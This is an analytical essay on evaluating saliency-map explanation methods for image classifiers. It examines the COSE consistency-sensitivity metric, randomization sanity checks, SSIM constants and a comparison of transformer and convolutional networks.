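Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity axiom concerns the scores within a single map, not a comparison of two maps. Sensitivity-n also applies to a single map. It requires the scores of every set of n pixels to add up to the amount by which removing those pixels lowers the output. When n is the total number of pixels, this is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients.

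Max-Sensitivity compares maps to measure instability, so lower is better. A uniform grey map gets 0 on both Max-Sensitivity and Daroya and colleagues' sensitivity, which is the best possible score on the first and the worst on the second.

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) uses "contrastivity" rather than "sensitivity" for a map's response to a change of class, and "continuity" for its robustness to small changes in the input. Both terms come from Co-12, a list of twelve properties of good explanations. In that list, "consistency" means that different models trained on the same data receive similar explanations, so readers who move between the two literatures have to check how the terms are defined in each.

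Their measurements also differ from those in COSE. For continuity, they add faint random noise to the image and compute the SSIM between the maps from before and after. For contrastivity, they compare the map for the predicted class with the map for another class drawn at random, using the same image and network, so the class being explained changes but the prediction does not.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

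An older way to test whether a map depends on the model is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones. A network with random weights cannot classify anything, so if its maps look the same as the trained network's, they can hardly explain what training added. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported this result for several methods. They suspected that the early layers dominate the maps, and that the architecture largely determines what those layers respond to, even before training.

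Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that for Integrated Gradients the similarity came from how the researchers had compared the maps. They had used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in the MNIST digits are black, so with a black baseline their scores are zero whatever the weights are. These shared zeros raise the correlation by themselves. If two lists have zeros in the same half of their positions and random positive numbers in the other half, their correlation is above 0.8.

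When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer had random weights. It then stayed there, because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, which don't depend on the weights. Multiplying a digit's pixels by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives two maps with a correlation of 0.42.

The original comparison had also used absolute values, so a pixel that counted for the digit looked the same as one that counted against it. Keeping the signs reduced the correlation to 0, even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy.

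Signs also matter for COSE. Its maps contain no negative numbers, so software has to convert any negative scores before the comparison. If it takes absolute values, a pixel can switch from supporting a class to opposing it without changing the map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, then expanded the experiment and reported correlations both with and without signs. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks for digits and clothes. They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and computed a new map at each step. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others trained, and got similar results.

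The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backprop, which computes gradients but discards the negative values at every ReLU on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost immediately when the values kept their signs.

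In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize them. These networks were over 95 per cent accurate on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class, although the network had learned no connection between the shape of a digit and its label.

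Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods with an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier. To explain the resemblance, they analyse a network with one convolutional layer, whose outputs pass through ReLU and are then summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring filter outputs are above zero. In an even patch of sky, these outputs all fall on the same side of zero, so the gradient is the same everywhere. The pattern differs at the edge of a wing, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

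Grad-CAM's good result depends on the similarity measure. When Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. COSE also uses SSIM, so its sensitivity scores may understate how much a Grad-CAM map depends on the network.

Randomization also confirms that Max-Sensitivity doesn't measure whether a map changes with the prediction. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Max-Sensitivity stayed almost the same as more layers received random weights. Infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the way the output responds to changes in the input, rose significantly from the second or third layer onwards.

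### When a map should survive random weights

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures can determine the outcome. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. If a network with random weights responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, both its map and the trained network's map may correctly mark the digit. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where photographs often have one centred object that matches the label.

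The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which pictures the researchers use to compare the networks. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what is visible. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first of two groups of classes, so the network had to find the espresso and ignore the baboon. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on such pairs until it was about 77 per cent accurate.

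With both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient, the maps marked both photographs when the network had random weights, but only the espresso after training. In another task, the researchers added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the addition. Both methods marked the digit for the first network and the addition for the second. These results are example maps rather than averages over a test set, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never responds to what a network has learned.

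Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it. But they argue that once the task no longer interferes with the test, the test is too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two tests. They computed maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backprop did clearly better on this faithfulness test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but worse than all three on the randomization test.

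Part of their explanation is that a faithful map should not change completely. Suppose the researchers randomize only the upper layers. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their learned weights, and g is the randomized upper layers. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel in the surface of a lake, the output can't respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after the randomization, and these shared zeros make the two maps more alike.

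Strong responses also tend to persist when the upper layers are given random weights. Binder and colleagues calculate how likely random weights are to reverse the order of two groups of activations (the values that neurons pass to the next layer). If the groups are the same size and every value in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3 per cent. So if φ responds strongly to a fish, the fish will usually still dominate the output.

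The architecture can also preserve a map, for example through the shortcuts in a ResNet. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated and the map barely changed. That was the correct result, since the network had barely changed. A method could score better on the test only by being less faithful, for example by adding noise to its maps.

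Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be pass or fail, and that researchers should not use the degree of change to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it limits what a pass proves. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomization test to the maps of a transformer called HiT, finds low similarity, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. But low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it depends on them in the right way.

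### Checkpoints from training

Daroya and colleagues avoid random weights for a different reason. They doubt that anyone can reliably predict how a map should respond when a researcher overwrites part of a network by hand. Instead, they use checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a network saved during ordinary training. Each is a working classifier, though perhaps a poor one.

In the supplement, they compare the maps from four early checkpoints with the map from the finished network for one image. The sensitivity values are:

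| Method | 0% trained | 10% trained | 20% trained | 30% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlurIG | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Guided IG | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Daroya and colleagues treat high values as good and count all five methods other than Grad-CAM++ and LIME as responsive. But how the values change across each row matters as much as how high they are. Grad-CAM's values fall steadily from 0.69 to 0.26, as one would expect if the network were gradually approaching its final state. Integrated Gradients drops from 0.82 to 0.47 and then stays level, although the network presumably kept learning. This may be because its maps differ by about this much between any two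 versions of a network, even very similar ones.

If so, the higher value at 30 per cent doesn't make Integrated Gradients the better method. The formula also counts a checkpoint only if it predicts a different class, and the supplement doesn't give the predictions for this image. If the network already predicted the right label at 30 per cent, a low value would be a good result.

Daroya and colleagues started with networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on birds, flowers and the other datasets. If "0% trained" means the start of fine-tuning, the lower layers could already detect feathers and petals. Binder and colleagues' argument would then imply that a faithful map should keep some of its structure throughout fine-tuning.

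Checkpoints also allow a test that doesn't depend on a single image. If a map reflects what the network has learned, maps from more accurate checkpoints should be closer to the final one. Daroya and colleagues found a significant positive correlation of this kind for Grad-CAM and LIME. They then made a similar comparison for transformed images, where the maps before and after the transformation should be more alike if the network's accuracy on the transformed images is higher. Daroya and colleagues report these correlations:

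| Method | Correlation between accuracy and map similarity |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.01 |
| BlurIG | −0.03 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.29 |
| Guided IG | −0.31 |

Only LIME and Grad-CAM have correlations with the expected sign, and both are weak. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in similarity. For SmoothGrad and Guided IG, the maps were more alike where the network was less accurate. LIME did best on this test but looked unresponsive in the table of checkpoints, which is another reason not to rely on a single image.

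### When two classes share the same evidence

The sensitivity criterion assumes that a network uses different parts of the picture to reach a different label, which is doubtful for closely related species. In summer, a common tern and an Arctic tern look much alike, but the common tern's beak usually has a black tip. Suppose a network tells them apart by the beak, and a change of contrast hides the tip. The label switches from "common tern" to "Arctic tern", but the network used the beak both times. A correct map marks the beak in both pictures, so the formula gives this pair a score near zero.

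The map has no way to express what changed. It gives the location of the evidence, but not what the network found there. With only two classes, a short calculation makes the problem exact. The two probabilities add up to 1, so p₂ = 1 − p₁, and for any image

$$\nabla p_2 = -\nabla p_1$$

A gradient map for the probability of one class is therefore the map for the other with the signs reversed. If the software takes absolute values, the two maps are identical. The same is nearly true with 200 species if the network splits almost all the probability between two of them.

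Like consistency, sensitivity depends only on the predicted label, not on the scores behind it. If slightly more brightness moves the probability of "common tern" from 51 to 49 per cent, the label can flip although almost nothing in the network has changed. A method then scores better on sensitivity if its two maps are very different. When the label stays the same, a method scores better on consistency if its maps are identical, even if the network's confidence has collapsed. A method that accurately followed the network's calculation would produce similar maps in the first case and different maps in the second, so it would score worse on both criteria.

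Daroya and colleagues' results for CUB200, a dataset of bird images, may be an example of shared evidence. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's COSE score, which combines consistency and sensitivity, is 44.01 per cent on CUB200 and about 62 per cent on each of the other four datasets. The score doesn't show which of the two criteria is responsible, but sensitivity is more likely, because they report that Grad-CAM's consistency was, if anything, slightly higher on convolutional networks than on transformers.

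They blame the breadth of Grad-CAM's maps. If the important difference between two birds is a small patch of colour, the map will highlight the same large area for both. On this reading, the network changed which details it used, but the map was too coarse to show the change. Integrated Gradients, which produces finer maps, scores 60.05 per cent on the same network and dataset.

Alternatively, the network may have relied on the same part of the bird for both species, in which case the small change in the map was accurate. Both explanations can be true together. ResNet-50's cells are so large that the Grad-CAM map could stay the same even if the network switched from using the beak to using the eye.

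Neither explanation fully accounts for ResNet-50's low score on CUB200. With Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt scores 60.61 per cent on CUB200 and Swin-T scores 62.51 per cent, although both have the same grid as ResNet-50 and had to separate the same species. The flowers in Oxford102 are also closely related classes, and Grad-CAM reaches 61.90 per cent there on ResNet-50. Something more specific to ResNet-50 and the CUB200 birds must contribute to the low score. Covering the beak before and after a change of label would show whether the network still relied on it, but Daroya and colleagues did not run this test.

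### Maps for the first and second choice

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested directly whether saliency maps differ between classes. For the same image and network, they used each saliency method to produce two maps, one for the highest-scoring class and one for the runner-up. They then took the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map and measured what share the two sets had in common.

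Two random selections of this size would share about 5 per cent of their pixels. Williamson and colleagues set a much more lenient standard and asked only whether the median overlap was significantly below 50 per cent. They drew 1,000 photographs for each network and kept those that the network classified correctly. All the methods they compared belong to the Grad-CAM family and differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps. On ImageNet, these combinations met the standard:

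| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201 | ConvNeXt-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| LayerCAM | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ablation-CAM | no | no | yes | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | no | yes | yes |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks. For ResNet-50 and VGG-19 its p-value was 1, which in this one-sided test means the overlap was clearly above half. The coarse grid makes this likely. Five per cent of the picture covers about two and a half cells of a 7 by 7 grid, so if the same cell scores highest for both classes, most of the selected pixels will coincide.

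How class-specific DenseNet-201's features looked depended on the layer from which Williamson and colleagues took the map. In the last convolutional layer, fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class, and the features looked unusually specific to each class. This result held up when the researchers retrained the network five times on another dataset. In the normalization layer that follows, nearly all the feature maps were active, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM all failed when the researchers used this layer. Williamson and colleagues tested no transformers, so their results can't show whether maps for transformers are more specific to a class.

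CASE, the method they propose, removes what the classes have in common. For each class it looks up the three classes with which the network most often confuses it, averages their gradients, and subtracts the part of the class's own gradient that points in the same direction. If γ is the gradient for the chosen class and γ̄ the average for the three others, the remainder is

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar{\gamma} \rangle}{\|\bar{\gamma}\|^2 + \epsilon}\, \bar{\gamma}$$

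where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method then computes the map from γ⊥ instead of γ. For two sharks, for example, this should remove the sea and the general outline and leave the features that separate the species.

If overlap between maps were an error, removing it should make the maps more faithful. Williamson and colleagues tested this by hiding the top 5 per cent of pixels and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. On ResNet-50 it fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference well within chance. On VGG-19 it fell by 0.132 with CASE, but by 0.154 with LayerCAM and 0.147 with Score-CAM, two methods that had failed the overlap test on that network. The researchers accept that the regions unique to a class do not always affect confidence most. This supports the shared-evidence objection, because pixels shared by two classes can matter as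 much to the prediction as pixels that separate them.

The results of Arrighi and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class with the map for a random other class, and the average SSIM was only 0.20 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on 50 classes of ImageNet. A random class usually has little to do with the image, whereas the runner-up is often a similar animal, so it makes sense that the runner-up's map overlaps more with the map for the predicted class. The two studies measure similarity differently, however, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

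Arrighi and colleagues also trained the same design with a supervised contrastive loss, which groups images of the same class together and pushes other images away. The SSIM between classes rose to 0.34, which is worse by the contrastivity criterion, while the faithfulness score improved from 0.17 to 0.10 (lower is better). The more class-specific maps again did not have the better faithfulness score, though Arrighi and colleagues caution that the contrastively trained networks may just cope better with the missing pixels in the faithfulness test.

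### How well random noise scores

Binder and colleagues' other explanation for the conflict between randomization and faithfulness tests is that noise lowers SSIM. For two maps A and B, SSIM is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + C_2)}{(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)}$$

where μ stands for the mean of a map, σ² for its variance and σ_AB for the covariance, which is positive if the two maps tend to be bright in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given means and as long as the covariance isn't negative, the expected size of the SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Two maps of unrelated random noise meet this condition.

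Consider a method that ignores both the image and the classifier and gives every pixel a random score between 0 and 1, with new numbers each time. Each map has a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/12, and the covariance of two such maps is about zero. The terms with the means cancel. With the constant that Daroya and colleagues print, C₂ = 0.03, the result is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{0.03}{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} + 0.03} \approx 0.15$$

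so the method's sensitivity is about 0.85. Many implementations of SSIM square the 0.03 first, and then noise scores above 0.99. In the supplement's example, SmoothGrad reached 0.85 and Integrated Gradients 0.82 for the untrained checkpoint, about the same as random numbers.

Those maps were not necessarily noise, but we can't rule that out from the number alone. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so sharply from one input to the next that their statistics resemble noise. Binder and colleagues note that gradient times input inherits this property, as do Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. Integrated Gradients may therefore have done better on the bird photographs partly because its maps are unstable, and not only because it captures fine detail.

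Random saliency maps have an SSIM of 0.15 whether or not the prediction changes. Because sensitivity measures dissimilarity (1 − SSIM) and consistency measures similarity, random maps score 0.85 on sensitivity but only 0.15 on consistency.

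## Combining the two criteria in one score, COSE

A uniform grey map is perfectly consistent, and random noise is highly sensitive, so a method can do well on either criterion without explaining anything. Daroya and colleagues therefore combine the two in a single score, COSE, which is their harmonic mean in per cent:

$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{sensitivity} \cdot \text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{consistency}} \times 100\%$$

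With an ordinary average, a method could make up for failing one criterion by doing well on the other. The harmonic mean largely prevents this:

| Consistency | Sensitivity | Ordinary average | COSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 18.1% |
| 1 (uniform grey map) | 0 | 50.0% | 0% |
| 0.15 (random noise) | 0.85 | 50.0% | 25.5% |

COSE never exceeds twice the smaller of consistency and sensitivity, and it rises fastest when a method improves the lower of the two. If consistency is 0.9 and sensitivity is 0.5, raising sensitivity by 0.1 brings COSE to 72.0 per cent, while raising consistency by 0.1 brings it to only 66.7 per cent.

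The disadvantage is that a single number doesn't show which criterion a method is failing. A score of 64.3 per cent could also come from a consistency of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.9. Daroya and colleagues' main results table gives only COSE. When they plotted the scores against the strength of the transformations, consistency and sensitivity moved in opposite directions while COSE stayed about level.

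### The three parts of SSIM

Consistency and sensitivity are both averages of SSIM values, so COSE depends heavily on how SSIM works. The formula is the product of three comparisons, which *Understanding SSIM* (2020) examines one at a time:

$$l = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1 + \mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2} \qquad c = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_A\sigma_B}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2} \qquad s = \frac{C_3 + \sigma_{AB}}{C_3 + \sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

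The luminance term l compares the mean brightness of the two saliency maps, which is their average importance score. The contrast term c compares how widely the scores spread around their means. The structure term s measures whether the two maps are bright in the same places. Without its constant, s would be the ordinary correlation coefficient.

By convention, C₃ is half of C₂. The numerator of c is then twice the denominator of s, so the two cancel, and the product of the three terms is the shorter SSIM formula that Daroya and colleagues use.

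SSIM can be negative, because the covariance in its structure term can be, but Daroya and colleagues write that it lies between 0 and 1. *DSSIM* (2022) gives the range as −1 to 1 and adds that most values are positive in practice. Suppose one map marks the left half of a picture and the other marks the right half. If we compute SSIM once over the whole picture, with Daroya and colleagues' printed constants, we get −0.89. This pair would contribute 1.89 to the sensitivity average, although the highest value should be 1.

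The mistake probably did little harm. In the examples in Daroya and colleagues' supplement, all 35 consistency values are positive and all 28 sensitivity values are below 1.

Most software computes SSIM in a small window that slides across both pictures, usually 11 by 11 pixels with more weight at the centre, and averages the results rather than computing it over the whole picture at once. With the left and right halves, most windows contain only black in one map and only white in the other, so the average is near 0 instead of −0.89.

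Small windows are a problem for smooth maps. *Understanding SSIM* compares a picture that gets steadily brighter from left to right with its mirror image. At 16 by 16 pixels, the structure term is −0.90, as expected for opposite slopes. At 256 by 256 pixels, it is 0.86, because the brightness changes so little within each window that the constant in the term outweighs the covariance. The two pictures therefore score as nearly alike. A Grad-CAM map is also smooth, because it is a small grid enlarged to the size of the photograph, so SSIM may miss real changes in it.

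Daroya and colleagues chose SSIM because it is based on human perception. *Understanding SSIM* disputes this basis, reporting no scientific support for the idea that the structure term matches what people see as structure. It also cites experiments in which SSIM without its constants very closely tracked the mean squared error, a simple measure of pixel differences. This matters less for COSE than for judging photographs, because COSE is meant to measure how much the importance scores changed, whether or not a person would notice.

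### Which constants the experiments used

Daroya and colleagues give the constants as C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.03, both in the preprint and in the workshop proceedings. In the usual definition, 0.01 and 0.03 are not the constants themselves. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) calls them K₁ and K₂ and computes the constants from them:

$$C_1 = (K_1 L)^2 \qquad C_2 = (K_2 L)^2$$

Here L is the range of the pixel values, which is 1 for maps with scores from 0 to 1, so the usual constants are 0.0001 and 0.0009. The printed C₁ is 100 times as large as usual, and the printed C₂ is about 33 times as large.

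The difference matters most for maps with little contrast. If two maps are uncorrelated and have the same mean and the same variance v, then their SSIM is C₂ / (2v + C₂):

| Each map | Variance | SSIM, printed constants | SSIM, usual constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel in 100 white, the rest black | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| random numbers between 0 and 1 | 0.083 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| half the pixels white, half black | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

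With the printed constants, two maps that each mark one per cent of the pixels, and overlap no more than they would by chance, get an SSIM of 0.6. If the prediction changed between them, the pair contributes only 0.4 to the sensitivity average, compared with 0.96 under the usual constants. The printed constants would therefore make maps that mark a few fine details look more consistent and less sensitive than they are.

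The constants also affect dark areas, which may cover most of a saliency map. Suppose an area is black in one map and has 10 per cent brightness in the other. With the usual C₁, the luminance term is about 0.01, so this small difference makes the areas count as almost completely different. With the printed value, the term is 0.5.

The printed constants also affect smooth maps. For example, one Grad-CAM map might rise steadily from 0 to 1 within a 32-pixel cell while another falls from 1 to 0. With the usual window, the structure term is −0.66 for the usual constants but 0.74 for the printed ones, so the printed constants would make even completely reversed maps look similar in structure.

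The experiments may have used the usual constants rather than the printed ones, but this is unconfirmed. SmoothGrad's consistency for the flipped satellite image was 0.12. With the printed constants, two uncorrelated maps with equal means would need a variance of 0.11 to score that low, which is more than the variance of uniformly distributed random numbers. Different means or a negative covariance could also explain the low score.

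### The ranking of the seven methods

The table below gives each method's score averaged over all networks and datasets. The middle column shows how often each method scored highest in the 40 combinations of network and dataset. The last column gives the scores when Spearman rank correlation is used instead of SSIM.

| Method | COSE with SSIM | Combinations in which it came first | COSE with Spearman |
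|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 65% | 77.84% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% | 22.5% | 62.91% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% | 5% | 59.60% |
| LIME | 60.11% | 0% | 66.88% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 0% | 58.65% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% | 2.5% | 56.03% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% | 5% | 56.41% |

Grad-CAM's ranking depends on the dataset. In Daroya and colleagues' averages for each backbone, the scores differ between convolutional networks and transformers, but Grad-CAM ranks first on all four backbones for CIFAR-10, EuroSAT and Oxford102. For Caltech101, BlurIG ranks first on three backbones and Grad-CAM++ on the fourth. For the bird photographs in CUB200, Integrated Gradients ranks first on three.

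Some leads are tiny. In one case on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM beats Grad-CAM++ by 66.74 to 66.72 per cent. The table has no margins of error, and the slower methods (BlurIG, LIME and SmoothGrad) were tested on only 3,060 samples for each network and dataset, a tenth as many as the others.

Grad-CAM++ ranks last overall, even though Daroya and colleagues count it among the methods most robust to transformations. Its maps barely changed between checkpoints in the supplement's example, and because COSE is a harmonic mean, high consistency can't make up for low sensitivity.

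To judge whether 55 or 65 per cent is good, it helps to know what a method can score if its maps don't respond to the prediction at all. Suppose two maps from this method have an average SSIM of s, whether or not the label changes. Its consistency is then s and its sensitivity is 1 − s. These add up to 1, so

$$\text{COSE} = 2s(1 - s) \times 100\%$$

This reaches its maximum of 50 per cent when s is ½. All seven methods score above 50 per cent, some only slightly.

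A method that marks a new random one per cent of the pixels each time would score 48 per cent with the printed constants, less than 7 points below Guided IG and Grad-CAM++. With the usual constants it would score 8 per cent. The lower scores in the table therefore mean less if the printed constants were the ones used.

Grad-CAM is further from the line. A harmonic mean can't exceed the ordinary average, so Grad-CAM's COSE of 64.66 per cent means that its consistency and sensitivity add up to at least 1.29. The SSIM of its maps was therefore, on average, at least 0.29 higher when the prediction stayed the same than when it changed.

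This is evidence that the maps are related to the predictions, but the two sets of pairs differ in other ways. Only the sensitivity pairs include the checkpoints. Strong transformations are also more likely to change the label, and they may change the map whether or not the label changes. A fairer comparison would match pairs by the strength of the alteration.

### Spearman correlation instead of SSIM

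Daroya and colleagues also repeated the comparison with another similarity measure, which they call Pearson correlation in the paper but report as Spearman rank correlation in the supplement. Spearman correlation depends only on how the pixels rank by value, so brightness and contrast don't affect it, and it has no constants to choose. With this measure, random noise would get a COSE of about 0.

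They describe the results as very similar to those with SSIM. Grad-CAM stays first, but its lead over the next method grows from 1.4 points to 11, LIME moves from fourth place to second, and Guided IG drops to last.

Grad-CAM and LIME gain the most. They are also the two methods whose maps became more alike as accuracy rose, and the trend was steeper for Grad-CAM. These weak correlations come from the same networks and transformations as COSE, so they add only a little support.

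SSIM may underrate changes in smooth maps, which could explain Grad-CAM's gain. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with random weights, Grad-CAM's maps appeared to change much less when they measured similarity with SSIM, which fits this explanation. But Grad-CAM++'s maps are just as smooth, and its score rose by less than 2 points, so smoothness can't be the whole explanation.

The Spearman results make Grad-CAM's first place more credible, because they show that its rank does not depend on SSIM or its constants. They do not support the order of the other six methods, which depends on the similarity measure.

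### A method that only looks up the predicted class

Daroya and colleagues argue that a saliency map must balance consistency and sensitivity to show faithfully how a model behaves. Even if they are right, a method could achieve this balance without being faithful. The scores in the following hypothetical example are calculated, not measured.

A saliency method could store one picture of random black and white dots for each of the 200 species in CUB200. To "explain" a photograph, it would run the classifier and return the picture for the predicted species. Every photograph classified as a cardinal would get the same dots, wherever the bird is and whatever the network used to recognize it.

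If a change of brightness doesn't change the label, the map stays the same and the SSIM is 1. If the label changes, the method returns an unrelated pattern. With the printed constants, the SSIM of two such patterns is about 0.06, so the sensitivity is about 0.94. The same happens when an earlier checkpoint predicts a different species. On photometric transformations and checkpoints alone, COSE would be about 97 per cent, or 99.9 per cent with the usual constants.

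Geometric transformations are harder for this method because the dots don't move with the bird. Each image has 48 altered copies if we count six strengths for every transformation that has a range. Of these, 28 are photometric and 20 are geometric. Suppose the label is equally likely to stay the same for both types, and the method fails every geometric test, so that the patterns are unrelated once the software has undone the transformation. Its consistency is then

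$$\frac{28 \times 1 + 20 \times 0.06}{48} \approx 0.61$$

With a sensitivity of 0.94, this gives a COSE of about 74 per cent, almost 10 points more than Grad-CAM's overall score with SSIM. The usual constants give almost the same result. Replacing the dots with rings around the centre of the picture would raise the score further, because rings look the same after a flip and nearly the same after a rotation.

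The lookup method would also pass a test with random weights whenever the new weights changed the prediction. It would fail a faithfulness test, because hiding the pixels under its white dots would lower the class score no more than hiding the same number of random pixels.

None of the seven methods works like this, but part of their sensitivity may have a similar source. If the user always asks for a map of the predicted class, the method explains a different class score when the predicted label changes. Maps for two classes can differ even for the same photograph and network, as Williamson and colleagues' comparison of first and second choices showed. Some of the change in the map may therefore come from explaining a different class, and not from a change in what the network used.

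### A faithful method with a low score

A low COSE doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful either. A faithful map scores lower on consistency if the network keeps its label but switches to other evidence, as with the two dogs, and lower on sensitivity if the network uses the same evidence for two classes, as with the terns.

Suppose a method is perfectly faithful, and any two of its maps are either identical or completely different. In a third of the pairs with the same label, the network uses different evidence, so consistency is 0.67. In half of the pairs with different labels, the evidence is in the same place, so sensitivity is 0.5. These two values give the method a COSE of 57 per cent.

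We don't know how common such cases are for real photographs, and the proportions here are only illustrative. With these proportions, COSE would rank the faithful method below five of the seven real methods, and the table of random dots above them all.

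## The finding that transformers are better explained

Daroya and colleagues used COSE to compare networks as well as saliency methods. In the abstract, they write that most methods "could better explain transformer-based models over convolutional-based models". In the body, they make the stronger claim that transformers had a higher average COSE for every dataset and every saliency method. On their project page, they shorten this to "Transformers have better explanations than ConvNets".

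"Better" here means a higher COSE. The researchers also compared some maps by eye, using pictures from Oxford102 and Caltech101. They judged the maps for ViT-B/16 to be better than those for ResNet-50 with five of the methods, and about equal with Guided IG and SmoothGrad. Of the four networks, ViT-B/16 has the highest average COSE and ResNet-50 the lowest, so the pictures show the largest contrast.

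### The networks and their accuracy

Before fine-tuning, some of the networks had learned from ImageNet photographs with labels (supervised pre-training) and others from ImageNet photographs without labels (self-supervised pre-training). The paper speaks of eight types of model, which are the four backbones with each kind of pre-training. The supplement by Daroya and colleagues lists eleven, because ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 each have more than one self-supervised version. It gives these accuracies on the test images, in per cent (the averages in the last column are calculated from them):

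| Model | Pre-training | Caltech101 | CIFAR-10 | CUB200 | EuroSAT | Oxford102 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 94 | 85 | 81 | 94 | 82 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 93 | 84 | 73 | 96 | 85 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | 96 | 90 | 72 | 95 | 83 | 87.2 |
| ConvNeXt | supervised | 96 | 94 | 83 | 95 | 80 | 89.5 |
| ConvNeXt | SparK | 76 | 78 | 53 | 87 | 48 | 68.5 |
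| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 96 | 95 | 81 | 96 | 81 | 89.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | 97 | 95 | 75 | 98 | 91 | 91.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | 91 | 93 | 77 | 96 | 78 | 86.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | iBOT | 96 | 95 | 73 | 97 | 89 | 90.0 |
| Swin-T | supervised | 96 | 92 | 84 | 96 | 84 | 90.4 |
| Swin-T | iBOT | 96 | 95 | 80 | 97 | 88 | 91.3 |

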